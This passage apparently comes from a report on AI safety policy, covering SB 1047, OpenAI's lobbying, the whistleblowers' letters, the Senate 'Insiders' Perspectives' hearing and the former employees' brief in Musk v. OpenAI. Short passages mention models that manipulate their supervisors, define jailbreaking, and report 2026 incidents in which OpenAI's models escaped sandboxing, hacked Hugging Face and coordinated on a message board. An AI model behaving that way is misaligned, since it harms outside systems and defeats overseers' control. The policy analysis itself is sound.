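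If managers cut the four-week test to one week to keep the March date, the company would break the law, because SB 1047 required it to carry out its protocol as written. An engineer who told the attorney general would have legal protection, which the engineer might not have had without the bill. The auditor might also find the shortened test in the records, but perhaps months after the release, because the bill required a yearly audit, not one at each model's launch. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, but could win a fine only by showing that the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The fine could reach $15 million, or $45 million for a later violation.

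### OpenAI's letter and the reply from Saunders and Kokotajlo

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had signed one of the company's separation letters, wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safety. He objected mainly to a state regulating frontier models. He argued that whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a national security question, and that the people best able to answer it work for federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute and the intelligence agencies. He said states that hired their own experts would draw on the same small pool and leave everyone with less expertise.

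Kwon also argued that a single federal framework would help the United States compete with China better than a "patchwork of state laws". He warned that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought states should stick to narrower matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and data centre construction.

According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was nearly right, because Kwon named the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that the federal government should handle such matters. He did not claim that any requirement was unworkable or mention audits or whistleblowers.

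William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo answered a day later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" that the company was lobbying against the bill.

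They said congressional leaders had made clear that they would not pass meaningful AI rules. They argued that none of the federal measures OpenAI had cited protected whistleblowers or stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that a later federal law could override California's. The bill's text supported this point, since the bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted it.

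They called the fear that companies would leave California "contrived". They said OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. Moving would not exempt a company from the bill either, since it applied to anyone doing business in California. Wiener made the same point to Fortune (2024), calling the threat a "tired argument".

They also argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in its commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. This was fair for testing and safeguards but less true of audits and fines, which the 2023 White House commitments did not include.

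To show why voluntary commitments were not enough, Saunders and Kokotajlo listed episodes from OpenAI's recent past, including its exit agreements, a security breach, the firing of a colleague who had raised security concerns, and the loss of prominent safety researchers. Most of this was already public. They were less careful when they wrote that GPT-4 "was deployed prematurely in India" in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures, because they did not say that Microsoft had run the test, as Kokotajlo had told the New York Times in June. They conceded that none of the episodes had caused catastrophic harm, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. No past record could confirm or refute that explanation, so the strength of their argument depends largely on how soon the reader expects such systems.

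The two men accused OpenAI of bad faith because Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it "when actual regulation is on the table". Altman did ask the Senate for regulation in 2023, but he asked for federal regulation, so opposing a state bill did not flatly contradict his request. The accusation is stronger against the company's general position on regulation, since the federal bills that Kwon endorsed would mainly have supported research, education and the AI Safety Institute. *Disappointed but not surprised* reproduces a TechCrunch story in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with this account of its position and had endorsed AI bills in Congress.

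Saunders and Kokotajlo praised the bill for making companies publish their safety protocols, protecting whistleblowers and penalising companies that caused harm by misleading the public. They did not mention audits, although the bill then included a yearly one. In the June letter they had wanted employees to be able to go public when other channels failed, but they now said that the bill struck "a careful balance" by protecting only disclosures to government officials.

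Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter came too late to change much in the bill. Legislators had made the main amendments a week earlier, and LexBlog reported that the changes made the week of the letter were apparently limited to the membership of the Board of Frontier Models. Anthropic did influence the text. It asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without fully endorsing it. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's but disagreed with some of the changes.

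The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### The statement of 9 September

While the bill was on Newsom's desk, a group of current and former employees urged him to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* counted "around 120" signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gave the figure as 113. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes a later claim by the bill's sponsors of more than 120. Nobody explained the difference, but extra names may have arrived after publication, or people may have counted the anonymous signatories differently. By any of these counts, the group was about nine times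 the size of the one in June.

The signatories warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The passages that Axios and Tech.co quoted don't mention outside auditors, even though the bill would have required an outside audit every year. The signatories supported a bill that included audits, but their statement is poor evidence that audits were what they most wanted.

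The signatories were more senior than those of the June letter. They included Jan Leike, the former co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI; and Geoffrey Hinton, who had endorsed the June letter and could sign this one as a former Google researcher. Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed.

Only about a third of the 113 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, although Tech.co described the statement as a rebellion against employers. Tech.co quoted a San Francisco Standard count of 37 such employees: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Others were former employees, who risked less, or worked for companies whose leaders were friendlier to the bill. Keele's boss, Musk, supported it. Leike and Olah worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written to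 Newsom cautiously supporting it.

The Nation (2024) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was therefore helping to fund a campaign against a bill that its chief executive thought would probably do more good than harm.

These counts don't show what most staff at the companies thought. The signatories were self-selected, and neither news report compared their number with the size of the workforce. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reasons to keep quiet even if they agreed, particularly at OpenAI after the dispute over exit agreements. Others may not have signed because they disliked the bill. Wiener's office said that polls showed tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill, but did not name the polls, and "tech workers" includes many people who have never worked on a frontier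 model.

The 37 signatories who publicly disagreed with their employers still matter because they are evidence that some people with inside knowledge of the technology did not think the bill would seriously damage it. They had little to gain by speaking out, which makes them harder to dismiss than a former employee with a grievance or an Anthropic researcher, whose company had already found the bill acceptable.

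### The opponents' case

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most careful argument against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported the bill's whistleblower protections, so she agreed with the June signatories on the issue that had united them.

Her first objection was that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Nobody had standardised tests for determining with confidence whether a model would cause a critical harm, yet the bill attached legal liability to that judgement. Her letter was out of date in saying that companies would have to "adhere to" voluntary guidance that did not yet exist, since from July the bill had only required them to consider it. The final text also called for "reasonable care" in testing, which allows for uncertainty.

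But a flexible law does not remove this problem. An auditor could check whether a company had run the tests it promised, but without agreed tests, the auditor could not easily judge whether the company's tests would have detected a dangerous model. A company with a weak protocol might therefore pass its audit. To address this, the bill would have let the attorney general and the courts compare a company's protocol with those of similar developers. That would have helped with a company that lagged behind its rivals, but much less if the whole industry's tests were poor.

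Opponents worried most about the bill's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Start-ups could not afford to train a $100 million model, but many built their products on models that larger companies gave away. Lofgren argued that if the original developer was liable for what others did with its model, it would stop releasing the weights. As evidence that companies hold back products for legal reasons, she cited Meta's recent decision not to release some advanced models in Europe. She also cited a federal report from July 2024 that had recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and developers, warned that start-ups would become more dependent on proprietary systems. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called some of the bill's requirements "technically infeasible".

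Supporters replied that the bill was designed to exempt small companies, and Wiener amended it to address some concerns about open models. According to TIME, he believed the amendments had dealt with the shutdown problem because the original developer no longer had to be able to shut down a model outside its control. The final text explicitly included this limit, and it also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

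These changes did not remove the whole burden. The developer's protocol still had to explain how its tests covered later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company can detect misuse of a closed model and withdraw access, but before releasing an open one it would have to decide whether the model would be acceptably safe even after someone removed its safeguards. That is harder, and it could have led Meta or others to keep their most capable models closed. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. The bill was meant to keep the weights private if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, but if the danger is imaginary, start-ups would lose a free tool with no gain in safety.

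Lofgren thought the danger was largely hypothetical and wanted lawmakers to deal first with existing harms, such as discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, also opposed the bill, while Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Prominent experts were on both sides, so legislators could not settle the matter by deferring to them.

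Business groups mostly repeated the arguments about innovation and federal authority. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, said the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The federal argument also had political support. Eight members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

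Much of the federal work that the bill's opponents had in mind did not last. In August 2024, Kwon had pointed to Biden's executive order as part of the alternative to state law, and President Trump rescinded it five months later. Opponents could not have known this would happen, but an executive order is always easier to undo than a statute. Saunders and Kokotajlo had also been right that Congress was unlikely to act soon.

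### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, a day before his deadline. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) noted that the bill had divided the industry, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed and Anthropic and Musk cautiously in favour.

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because of how it chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that by looking only at the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities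 were developing, and thought the bill lacked that basis.

The point about size is partly right. Training a model of a given ability tends to get cheaper, and California's agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum. A dangerous model that cost $60 million would not have been covered until the legislature changed the law. His complaint about basic functions is weaker. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. The duties fell on the company that trained the model, and they concerned its potential for mass casualties and other critical harms, which remains the same even if most customers use the model for routine tasks.

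Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument and was closer to its former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo on whether California could act without waiting for Congress. He disagreed with those who thought California had no role in matters of national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

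Newsom was closer to Lofgren on the evidence. Both used the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" to describe the policy they wanted. Newsom did not cite her, and the phrase is ordinary enough that he may not have taken it from her letter.

Newsom's veto message does not mention either of the employees' letters, audits or whistleblowers. It does touch on one of their premises. They had said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, and he said that smaller ones might too. That would be a reason to extend the bill, not to reject the duties it placed on large developers. Saunders and Kokotajlo had argued mainly from how one company treated critics, followed its safety procedures and guarded its models. Newsom did not say that they were wrong or had exaggerated, and if they were right, changing the size threshold would not have fixed the problem.

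Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's objections contradicted each other, because they implied that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he said he would have welcomed this advice while he could still amend the bill. He added that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He said he would work with the expert group Newsom was setting up, and he introduced the narrower SB 53 the next year.

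In his statement, he credited campaigners "from Hollywood to women's groups to youth activists". He quoted Hinton but did not otherwise credit the lab employees, who were one part of a large coalition. The sponsors said that more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and that 77 per cent of California voters supported it.

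## The Senate hearing of 17 September 2024

Twelve days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, four people who had worked inside AI companies or overseen them testified under oath to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The former employees had chosen what to discuss in their open letters, but at the hearing senators could ask them for examples, and some did.

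### The witnesses

William Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee among the four witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed him as a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and he attached the Right to Warn letter to his testimony. Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board, so she could describe what the company's leaders told the board, but she had seen less of the daily work. By 2024 she was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

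Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Microsoft and then at Google, where she started the Ethical AI team. She helped invent "model cards", documents that explain what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. By the time of the hearing she worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but she testified in a personal capacity. David Evan Harris had worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams dealing with election interference and responsible AI. He told the senators that neither team still existed. By the time of the hearing he taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised a campaign group that had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes.

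Only Saunders and Toner knew OpenAI from the inside, so Mitchell and Harris could not confirm what Saunders said about it, but they described similar incentives elsewhere. Mitchell said that people who work on safety are rarely promoted because they cannot point to the bad headlines they prevented. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their staff had nothing to show in a performance review. These accounts suggest that the problem was not unique to OpenAI, though they concern social media and earlier AI products as much as frontier models.

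### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal invited the witnesses to suggest improvements to his and Hawley's existing plan for an AI law. The two senators had announced the plan on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The senators proposed a new independent oversight body in their one-page framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published. Companies would have to register with it if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and serious incidents. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest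 rules.

The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies responsible. They proposed making clear that Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Other parts of the framework covered export controls, deepfake labels, and a right to human review when companies use AI to make important decisions about people.

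The senators' proposal was much stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It would have required a company to hold a licence, whereas the California bill let a company release a model on its own judgement and face an audit later. But the senators did not define "sophisticated", or say who would carry out the tests or how badly a model would have to perform for its developer to lose the licence. They also left out whistleblower protection, which every witness who discussed it thought essential.

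### What each witness asked for

Saunders wanted the law to require third-party testing before and after deployment. One reason to test again after release is "jailbreaking", in which users write prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Saunders told the senators that every current system was vulnerable to it. He said that the test results "must be shared", but not with whom. A regulator could act on a report about a dangerous capability, but publishing it in full might help someone misuse the model.

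He also asked for a clear point of contact for whistleblowers and for legal protection that would cover reports of risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Under questioning, he said employees did not know which part of the government had the expertise to understand their concerns or the power to act on them. He endorsed the independent oversight body and the transparency rules in the senators' framework but did not mention licensing.

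Toner suggested that Congress require audits for some AI systems and set up a federal authority to license the auditors. She described auditors as a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure, since a company could show them confidential information that it would not publish. Licensing would have filled a gap in SB 1047, under which nobody would have vetted the auditors, but it would not have given them a standard to audit against. Toner said that there was no agreed scientific method for assessing a model's risks, and she did not specify which systems should be audited.

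She also proposed requiring developers of high-stakes systems to disclose how they tested their models, how they used them internally and what had gone wrong in practice. She wanted Congress to write into law the reporting duties that President Biden's administration was then developing. Those duties rested on an executive order, so President Trump was able to end them by rescinding it four months later. Her other proposals included whistleblower protection, clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm, research into measuring AI, and faster government hiring.

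In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) put most weight on documentation. She proposed that companies record their work at each stage, from preparing the data to training, evaluating and deploying the model. Before building a large system, a company would have to show that it had studied the foreseeable harms. She offered a chart for studying them, on which developers list a system's intended and unintended users, the people it affects, and the settings in which people might use it. She preferred rules about what a company must show over rules about how it must work. For example, a company might have to show that its system performs fairly for women and men, but could choose how to achieve that.

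The auditors Mitchell proposed would work in private, as financial auditors do, and sign non-disclosure agreements. They would check a company's training data, its tests, and its account of how the data affected the model's behaviour. She called existing whistleblower protection "virtually meaningless", because employers can usually dismiss American workers without giving a reason and then deny retaliating. She wanted a government-supported body that technology workers could contact, much as people in finance can go to the SEC. She also asked for research funding, including support for NIST, the federal standards agency, and for a national programme that gives researchers access to computing power.

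Harris was the strongest supporter of the senators' framework. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said he would have recommended its licensing, liability and "provenance" rules even if he had never read it. Provenance rules would require companies to label AI-generated content with marks that are hard to remove. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what good a licence would do, Harris compared AI with law and medicine, where people who break their profession's code can lose the right to practise. He also opposed any exemption for models whose weights are public, because a company can never recall them.

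To show why the rules had to be binding, Harris described Facebook's 2018 decision to show users fewer viral videos. TikTok offered those videos instead, and Facebook and its sister company Instagram later promoted much the same kind of video to win users back. The example supports the general point that a company that holds back alone may lose business to a less careful rival, while a law would restrain both. Harris also warned that lobbyists in California had often got legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which made requirements optional.

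Toner cited Microsoft's launch of GPT-4 in India, which she said reached tens of thousands of users without the joint safety board's approval. The four approaches would have handled the launch differently. Saunders's outside testers would have examined the model before those users got it, but they might have found it safe enough and never learned that anyone had bypassed the board. Toner's proposed auditor would have asked for evidence of the board's approval and found none. Mitchell would have required the companies to document who might use the model and what could go wrong. Under Harris's approach, the companies would have risked losing a licence and, if the model had harmed anyone, having to pay damages.

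Mitchell and Saunders also disagreed about the source of danger. Mitchell argued that a model is most likely to behave harmfully when its training data contains something similar, so careful study of the data should give good warning. She thought this applied to deception and weapons as well as to bias, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction therefore needed largely the same solutions. Saunders feared systems that would find "novel ways to manipulate their supervisors". If he was right, a company could document its data thoroughly and still miss the behaviour. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether models can do things absent from their training data. Until that is settled, her documentation cannot replace the testing Saunders wanted.

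Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended the hearing and had worked on whistleblower protection, lists three recommendations that kept coming up: protection for whistleblowers, money and training for government, and independent oversight with standard reporting. The agreement on "independent oversight" hid differences, however, since the term could mean a test of a model, an audit of a company or a licence to operate.

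### Checking Saunders's claims

OpenAI had no witness at the hearing. Its nearest reply was its July letter to the five senators, in which Jason Kwon wrote that the company was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", NDTV reported. The letter gave a general assurance, while Saunders made four claims specific enough to compare with the evidence.

Saunders described security gaps at OpenAI that could have let hundreds of engineers steal GPT-4, but he did not allege that anyone had exploited them. At the hearing, he said the gaps existed because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to make its researchers use more secure but slower systems.

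No public document confirms Saunders's claim, and Kwon's letter did not address it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his memo to the board about weak security supports the claim, but he was another former employee in dispute with the company. Saunders's testimony is not proof, but it deserves weight because he was speaking under oath about something he could have observed directly.

In a September 2026 letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) accused OpenAI of "significant security errors", including failures in "sandboxing" (confining a model to an isolated environment). The letter concerned incidents in which OpenAI's models had attacked outside systems. It does not show that staff could have stolen a model years earlier.

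Toner's auditors or the senators' oversight body could have looked for such gaps, but third-party testing of models, the remedy Saunders emphasised, would not have found them.

Five days before the hearing, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Saunders called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

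Saunders was repeating OpenAI's own finding. The safety report OpenAI published with o1 rated the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "medium" because the model could help experts. It added that such experts already knew a great deal, and that the model could not replace the laboratory skills a novice would lack. Saunders mentioned that the help was for experts but left out these limits. His word "first" is fair if it means the first OpenAI model to reach that level on OpenAI's scale. It is harder to defend for all AI systems, because other companies used different tests.

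Later events made the warning look more serious. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "high" risk in biology. The company said this was a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. By then, according to OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) was testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and its access included versions of OpenAI's models with some guardrails removed.

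The o1 finding also counts slightly against Saunders's wider complaint, because OpenAI found the capability in its own tests and published the result. Saunders accepted that the company had "pioneered aspects of this testing". He worried that a rushed test would miss something in a later model. No law required the company to run such tests or report the results.

Saunders said that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour, often telling customers when a product would arrive and only then working out how much safety work it could do. Toner supported him with two examples that were already public, the launch in India and OpenAI's release of GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it. She said staff had raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

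Other OpenAI staff shared Saunders's complaint. The Washington Post had reported in July that some thought the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The India example is weaker because Microsoft, not OpenAI, went ahead without approval. Neither witness produced a test record or identified a dangerous capability that OpenAI had missed. When the Post asked about lawmakers' concerns, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company took its role in developing safe AI "very seriously" and was working with policymakers, but she did not say how long the tests had taken.

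Hawley tried to find out whether OpenAI had misled the subcommittee. He read Toner a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony and asked whether it was accurate. In it, Altman said that before every release OpenAI did extensive testing and brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". Toner said it was possible to describe the company's activities that way. She said the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team had joined the project at the start or a couple of weeks before the launch.

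Toner's answer was fairer to Altman, and more useful, than the one Hawley's question invited. A company can truthfully say that it tests every model even if the tests are too short to find much. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

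In his prepared statement, Saunders said that AGI could arrive in "as little as three years", and TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported the figure. At the end of the hearing, he clarified that he saw a 10 per cent or greater chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, but thought it would probably take longer. This is a much more modest claim than the three-year figure alone suggests, though it would still justify preparation.

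Saunders overstated one of his examples. He said o1 had gone from failing to qualify for an international programming competition to winning a gold medal. In its announcement, OpenAI said that a version of o1 trained for programming had ranked in the middle of the field under the competition's rules. It passed the gold medal score only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 attempts at each problem instead of the usual 50. But Saunders was right about the direction of progress, because an OpenAI system reached a gold medal score under the normal limit the next year.

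The other witnesses did not endorse his forecast. Toner said that many people at the leading companies expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years and some in one to three, and that she did not know who was right. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system and would rather see companies build models for particular tasks. Her employer's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had been blunter a few days earlier, calling it "cheap snake oil" to give the impression that technology is human (The Washington Times, 2024).

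Saunders's three years run until September 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) describes AI agents that set up a message board to coordinate while they looked for security flaws in other companies' systems. Saunders had named cyberattacks by autonomous AI as one of the main dangers of AGI. That warning has held up well, although OpenAI's definition of AGI also requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

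Harris suggested that the date might not matter much. He had attended conferences with researchers who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, while his own work concerned bias and deepfakes, but he said both groups wanted licensing, registration, liability and provenance. Blumenthal agreed that Congress should act without waiting for experts to settle the date. This argument is persuasive for measures that help in either case, such as whistleblower protection, but less so for expensive ones. Requiring a licence for every sophisticated general-purpose model is easier to justify if such models may soon be able to cause a catastrophe than if the main danger is misleading videos.

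### Would regulation slow innovation?

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked all four witnesses whether regulation would hold back innovation or put American companies at a disadvantage abroad. None of them thought these concerns were a good reason to do nothing.

Toner said that badly designed rules could do a lot of damage but good ones could encourage invention. When regulators made banks pay for credit card fraud, she said, the banks developed better security. She added that many people did not trust AI, and that companies would sell more of it if rules made it more reliable. As an example from research, Mitchell said people had once thought it impossible to guarantee privacy mathematically, but researchers found ways to do it after privacy became a goal. She warned against rules that dictate methods. A law that stopped a model from inferring someone's gender, for instance, might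 make it impossible to check whether the model treated women unfairly.

Saunders thought a disaster would harm innovation far more than regulation would, and pointed to how countries cut back on nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident. He preferred rules that take effect only when tests show a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Companies would know the requirements in advance, so they would not have to argue about them after spending billions of dollars on a model they were desperate to release. Toner recommended a similar approach in her written testimony and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary versions of it.

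Their design would leave most products alone, but it depends on tests that can detect the dangerous level. Zoe Lofgren had argued a month earlier that nobody had standardised such tests and concluded that SB 1047 was premature. Toner agreed about the science but drew the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that companies were building and selling more capable systems without waiting for better science, so a policy of "wait and see" would leave the public exposed. This is a good argument for disclosure, research and whistleblower protection, none of which requires a reliable test, but it does not answer Lofgren's objection to making a company liable for failing to predict what its model would do.

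Toner went too far when she said that almost none of the recommendations made that day would inhibit innovation at all. Harris wanted licensing, and Saunders wanted outside tests before deployment. Either could delay a product, and Saunders's complaint was that OpenAI had released products too soon. A better defence would have been that some delays are justified. Blumenthal and Hawley had invited no current executive and no critic of regulation, so nobody was there to make the opposing case.

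Earlier in the hearing, Hawley asked Toner to explain why competition with China was a poor excuse for inaction. She said that China regulated its own AI industry fairly heavily, had economic problems, and struggled to buy advanced chips because of American export controls. In her written testimony she called it "far from being poised to overtake the United States". Saunders added that a lead would be worth little if a foreign government could steal the models. Toner returned to the Judiciary Committee in April 2026 and, according to CSET (2026), described a related danger: "distillation attacks", in which Chinese companies train their own models on the output of American ones. These attacks don't require stealing a model's weights, so better internal security would not be enough to prevent them.

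Harris said that nearly all the chief executives of major AI companies had called for regulation, so they presumably did not think it would always impede innovation. He joked that their lobbyists must have missed the message, and he urged the senators to take the executives at their word. In May 2025, however, Altman and three other technology executives asked a different Senate committee for a hands-off approach, which Tech Policy Press called a notable shift for some of them.

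### What the senators promised

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he hoped the text of a bill based on the framework would be available "very, very shortly". He was careful not to claim their support for a text they had not seen. When he and Hawley announced the framework in September 2023, he had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy.

He made no other firm commitment but said he wanted to continue the conversation and develop standards and ways to enforce them. He compared the goal to the rules for new medicines, which a company must show to be safe and effective before selling them. Hawley said at the start that he hoped the testimony would help the senators legislate, but he set no date.

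Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said that two of her bills on AI in elections had passed through committee but that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was blocking a vote. TechTarget noted in its report on the hearing that Congress had yet to pass AI legislation. Chuck Grassley introduced his federal whistleblower bill the following year, by which time Republicans controlled the Senate and Blumenthal no longer chaired the subcommittee.

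## The former employees' brief in Musk v. OpenAI

By the spring of 2025, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. On 11 April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge in Oakland, California, to let them file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They wanted to explain why they thought OpenAI's nonprofit had to keep control of its business.

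### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and provided most of its early money. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) put his contribution at $38 million, while Musk's side told the court it was $44 million. Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of obtaining the money by promising that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and then enriching themselves through its for-profit business. He also sued Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI. OpenAI said that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023.

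The former employees were more concerned with OpenAI's plan, announced in December 2024, to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*, the new corporation would take over operational control, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and support charitable projects. Investors had made their current funding conditional on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025.

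Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking OpenAI's for-profit conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused it on 4 March 2025, about five weeks before the former employees submitted their brief. Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request block OpenAI for profit conversion* (2025) reported her finding that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. But she said she could bring the trial forward.

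### The argument for nonprofit control

Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who had represented OpenAI employees over the Right to Warn letter, filed the request. In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) named Lessig's clients as Steven Adler, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment research or policy at various times between 2018 and 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had also signed the 2024 letter, which, unlike this request, included anonymous signatories.

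The former employees argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission. They cited the OpenAI Charter, which commits the company to developing AGI for the benefit of all humanity. They also quoted Altman, who told the Senate in 2023 that "the Nonprofit's principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

They said OpenAI had used this structure to recruit, especially people who worried about safety. Some of them had reportedly turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed a nonprofit would keep OpenAI's work ethical. The twelve were well placed to describe what OpenAI had told recruits, and they had a personal grievance if the company was about to abandon the terms on which they had joined. Their accounts are weaker evidence that nonprofit control had made OpenAI's products safer.

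Their most specific argument concerned a promise in OpenAI's Charter, often called the "merge-and-assist" clause. If another safety-focused project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Keeping this promise could cost OpenAI's investors a fortune, but a nonprofit board could still order the company to do it because the directors' duty is to the mission, not to the investors.

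The former employees argued that shareholders in control of the business would have reason to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so", rather than help a safer rival. OpenAI could therefore "no longer credibly commit" to giving that help.

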